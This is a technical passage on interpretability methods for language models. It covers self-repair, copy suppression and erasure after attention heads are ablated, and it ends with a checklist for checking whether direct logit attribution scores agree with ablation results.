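GPT-2 Small also has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour another "love", and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers kept only this mechanism and replaced the rest of the head's activity with averages, they preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the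 model's output probabilities.

Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task. Backup heads also contribute, because a name mover's output makes them attend less to the name. Without that output, they attend more to the name and copy it themselves.

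The signal that controls the backup heads is mostly absent from the projected score. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that lies along the correct name's token vector and passed the rest to the later heads. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to the parts perpendicular to that vector, which add nothing to the projected score for "Mary".

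Copy suppression also shows that a head with a negative score for the correct answer can still be useful. The head that lowers "Mary" on these sentences improves GPT-2 Small's predictions on ordinary text, partly by preventing overconfidence.

### Self-repair of single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested how common this compensation is outside special tasks. They ablated single heads in several model families on text from the Pile, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the part of the direct effect that doesn't appear in the total effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its ablation lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair in this sense includes both backup and released erasure.

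A typical head has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so the researchers averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and very uneven. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose when they ablated a head that had been raising it. For one head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the direct effects were substantial but had no clear relation to the results of ablation.

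Self-repair occurs even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where the final normalisation is the only possible cause because the MLP doesn't read the attention output and no later block can respond. Across models, this normalisation made up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough.

A few neurons account for much of the rest. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP. In over 40% of the selected cases, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Such neurons often lower the correct token's score in the normal run and lower it less after the ablation. These neurons differ between prompts, so a list of erasing neurons found on one prompt is unlikely to work for another. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron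 was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may follow from the way layers gradually refine a prediction. If several heads can do the same job, the earliest one does it and writes a signal that it is done. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. This explanation fits the name movers, but it fits less well with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, because the researchers' informal tests suggested that other heads do not compensate for them.

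### Does the compensation exist before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is always the release of an opposition that was already present. They tested this on four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in only one detail, such as the name of a city.

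In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved the core's activation in steps from its value on one statement to its value on the partner statement. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later units, including neurons and parts of attention heads, contributed to the verdict.

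For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed linearly. As the core's signal weakened, 52 of these moved towards supporting the correct verdict and 16 moved away from it. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B changed from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at steps in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

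Ahmad and colleagues chose the units from the weights alone, by projecting what each unit writes onto the vocabulary and looking for words about truth or falsity near either end of the ranked list. Many of these units had little effect on the verdict in the normal run or opposed it. The token lists were useful for finding candidates but didn't reliably show what each unit did.

The straight lines are good evidence against a unit that suddenly switches on when something is missing. They don't rule out backup, however. In simplified form, the fitted line is

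$$E(\lambda) = b + g\lambda ,$$

where $E$ is the later unit's contribution and $\lambda$ is the core's signal, which is 1 in the normal run and 0 halfway between the two statements. A unit with $b = 0.8$ and $g = -0.8$ contributes nothing in the normal run and 0.8 when the signal is gone. This is the backup case again, except that the response is gradual.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates copy suppression from backup more directly. The researchers ablated a set of retrieval heads completely and, in a separate test, removed the heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. Backup heads contributed more after the full ablation but not after the selective removal, whereas copy-suppression heads did react to the selective removal. Suppression therefore seems to depend directly on what the retrieval heads write, while backup seems to depend on changes elsewhere in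 the network. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' conclusion that the two use different mechanisms.

Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. The experiments are too different for these figures to contradict each other. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's whole output, which often shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues swapped one neuron's activation for its value on a matched statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten it. They also studied only one true-or-false task, with its answer at a single position.

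### A head with high attribution whose output is erased

Erasure poses a particular problem for projection, because the early component still receives full credit for a vector that a later one removes. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They looked for components whose outputs disappear from the stream, using the ratio

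$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which measures how much of the vector $b$ is present in $a$. A ratio of 1 means that $b$ is fully present, 0 that none of it is, and a negative ratio that $a$ points against it.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of head 2 in layer 0 stayed near 1 until layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of layer 2's eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output.

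The researchers tested whether these six heads were responding to the early head by subtracting its output from the vectors the six copy from, leaving the stream itself unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention block was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads reading the early head's output.

They next compared the contributions of the early head and the erasing heads to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on the early head. The correlation was −0.70 and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. This is less than the 90.7% reported for the head's whole output vector because it concerns only the direction between two token vectors.

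Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which projection seems to overstate the early head's role. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model predicts "bottom" ahead of "top". The head's projected contribution favoured "bottom", but it stayed about the same across 300 trials in which they replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The other three prompts gave the same result. The same replacements strongly affected the four other heads with the highest attributions.

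They conclude that the early head doesn't contribute directly to these predictions. It would be more precise to say that its direct effect is considerable when measured against zero, but close to nothing when measured against its output on other text. The head writes a vector that favours "bottom" whatever the prompt contains, so the vector contributes to the logits but can't explain why the model chose "bottom" here.

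The evidence comes from one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the four tokens because their vectors align with the head's output. The result shows that high attributions can mislead in this way, but not how often they do.

*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) studies a related pattern, cancellation between neighbouring layers, in ten models with gated MLPs. The cancellation tends to be stronger at tokens where neurons that would normally reinforce the stream have slightly negative gates and so oppose it. The partial correlations range from −0.52 to −0.08 across models. Some of the cancellation may be a side effect of the activation function, though a correlation can't establish that.

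Opposite scores don't always mean erasure, either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads that help a model learn a task from examples in the prompt, and finds "writers" that support the correct label and "cancellers" that oppose it. In one setting with a 410-million-parameter model, ablating the writers lowered the correct label's score by 0.25, ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and ablating both left it almost unchanged.

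The cancellers seem to oppose the label largely independently of the writers, since in all six settings the effect of ablating both groups was within 0.09 of the sum of their separate effects. If the cancellers had been erasing the writers' output, ablating the writers would have left them nothing to erase, and ablating both groups would have had the same effect as ablating the writers alone, a drop of about 0.25.

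### What each measurement can miss

For a given baseline and a frozen scale, projection computes a component's direct effect on the logits exactly. This effect describes how the logits were produced in the run that actually happened, so a projected score can disagree with ablation and still be correct. Zhang and colleagues describe causal interventions, including ablation, as the gold standard for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, despite the computation they require. By that standard, every such disagreement would be an error in the projection.

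The total effect describes the ablated run, not the normal one. For the name movers, ablation alone would be more misleading than projection alone, because someone who saw only the 5% drop might conclude that the three heads barely matter, although they supply most of the support for the correct name in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should hold the original component or its would-be replacements responsible for an output. The answer depends on what we mean by "responsible", so more ablations won't settle it.

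Ablation can also put the network into states that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that the network may then behave erratically, and that some self-repair may be a by-product of the ablation. How serious this is depends partly on what value replaces the ablated activation.

Zero is the easiest replacement value, but it is rarely neutral. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. An activation of 2, halfway between them, favours neither verdict. Setting the activation to 0 moves it past the value for the false statement, which adds evidence for "false" as well as removing evidence for "true". On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where 1 is the normal signal and −1 the partner's, this ablation gives −2.

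Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a head's average output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced outputs with their averages over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name to choose.

An average activation can also be unnatural. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half, and a later neuron responds only when that activation is above 1.5. If the activation is replaced with its average of 1, the later neuron never responds, although it does on half of real prompts. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using activations from other prompts, but each replacement also brings in information from its own prompt, so the results need to be averaged over several replacements.

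Projection and ablation sometimes agree. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, compared its projected scores for individual heads with the results of ablating them and found a strong correlation. This agreement may not hold on other prompts, but it suggests that the disagreement in McGrath and colleagues' study isn't universal.

### Checking a projected score

Suppose projection shows that a component strongly favours one token over another. The following checks help establish what that means.

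1. **Measure logit differences throughout.** Ablation can shift all the logits together, which changes a token's raw logit but not its probability. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared the drop in a token's raw logit with the drop in its margin. In some settings with GPT-2, the two disagreed on the direction of the effect in 45% of cases.

2. **Vary the prompts and the correct answers.** A head that always favours "bottom" will also do so when the answer is "top". Averaging over prompts with different answers tends to cancel such fixed preferences, as Janiak and colleagues recommend.

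3. **Replace the component's input.** Run the component on unrelated text and project its output again. If the score hardly changes, the component isn't responding to this prompt. The original score minus the average score over many replacements gives the direct effect relative to ordinary text.

4. **Look for later components with opposite scores.** Project everything after the component in the normal run. If a later head has a large score of the opposite sign, remove the component's output from that head's input only, and see whether the score shrinks. If it does, the later head is erasing or suppressing what the component wrote. If it doesn't, the two may simply favour different tokens.

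5. **Patch one path at a time.** Replace the component's output along the direct route to the logits, then along routes through particular later heads or MLPs. This can locate a conversion that the projected score misses. It is important to record whether later MLPs may respond on the "direct" route, because published studies differ on this.

6. **Ablate with several baselines.** Use an average over closely matched prompts and outputs from at least a dozen or so other prompts, and treat zero as an extra comparison. If the baselines give very different effects, a single ablation result isn't reliable. Repeating the ablation with the final scale frozen shows how much of the difference from the projected score comes from normalisation.

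7. **Look for backup.** If the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, project the later components again after the ablation. Any that have gained influence are candidates for backup or released suppression. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) develops this into a search method, which removes the main circuit and then tests which previously weak components have become important. In the backup case from earlier, ablating the backup alone changes nothing, but ablating both layers lowers the score from 1 to 0.

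8. **Compare with other components.** *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another, with random heads and heads from the same layers as controls. In its test on GPT-2 Small, the five selected heads had a larger average effect than nearly all of 1,000 random draws. The study also found that the way the ablation is implemented matters, so it is worth checking that the code removes only the intended head's output.

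Projecting stored outputs takes little enough compute to do for every component, while ablations and path patching usually require many more runs. Using the projected scores to decide which components to ablate would leave out any layer like the one in the conversion case, which has a score of 0 and a total effect of 2. Ablating each layer once, whatever its score, is a simple way to find such layers.
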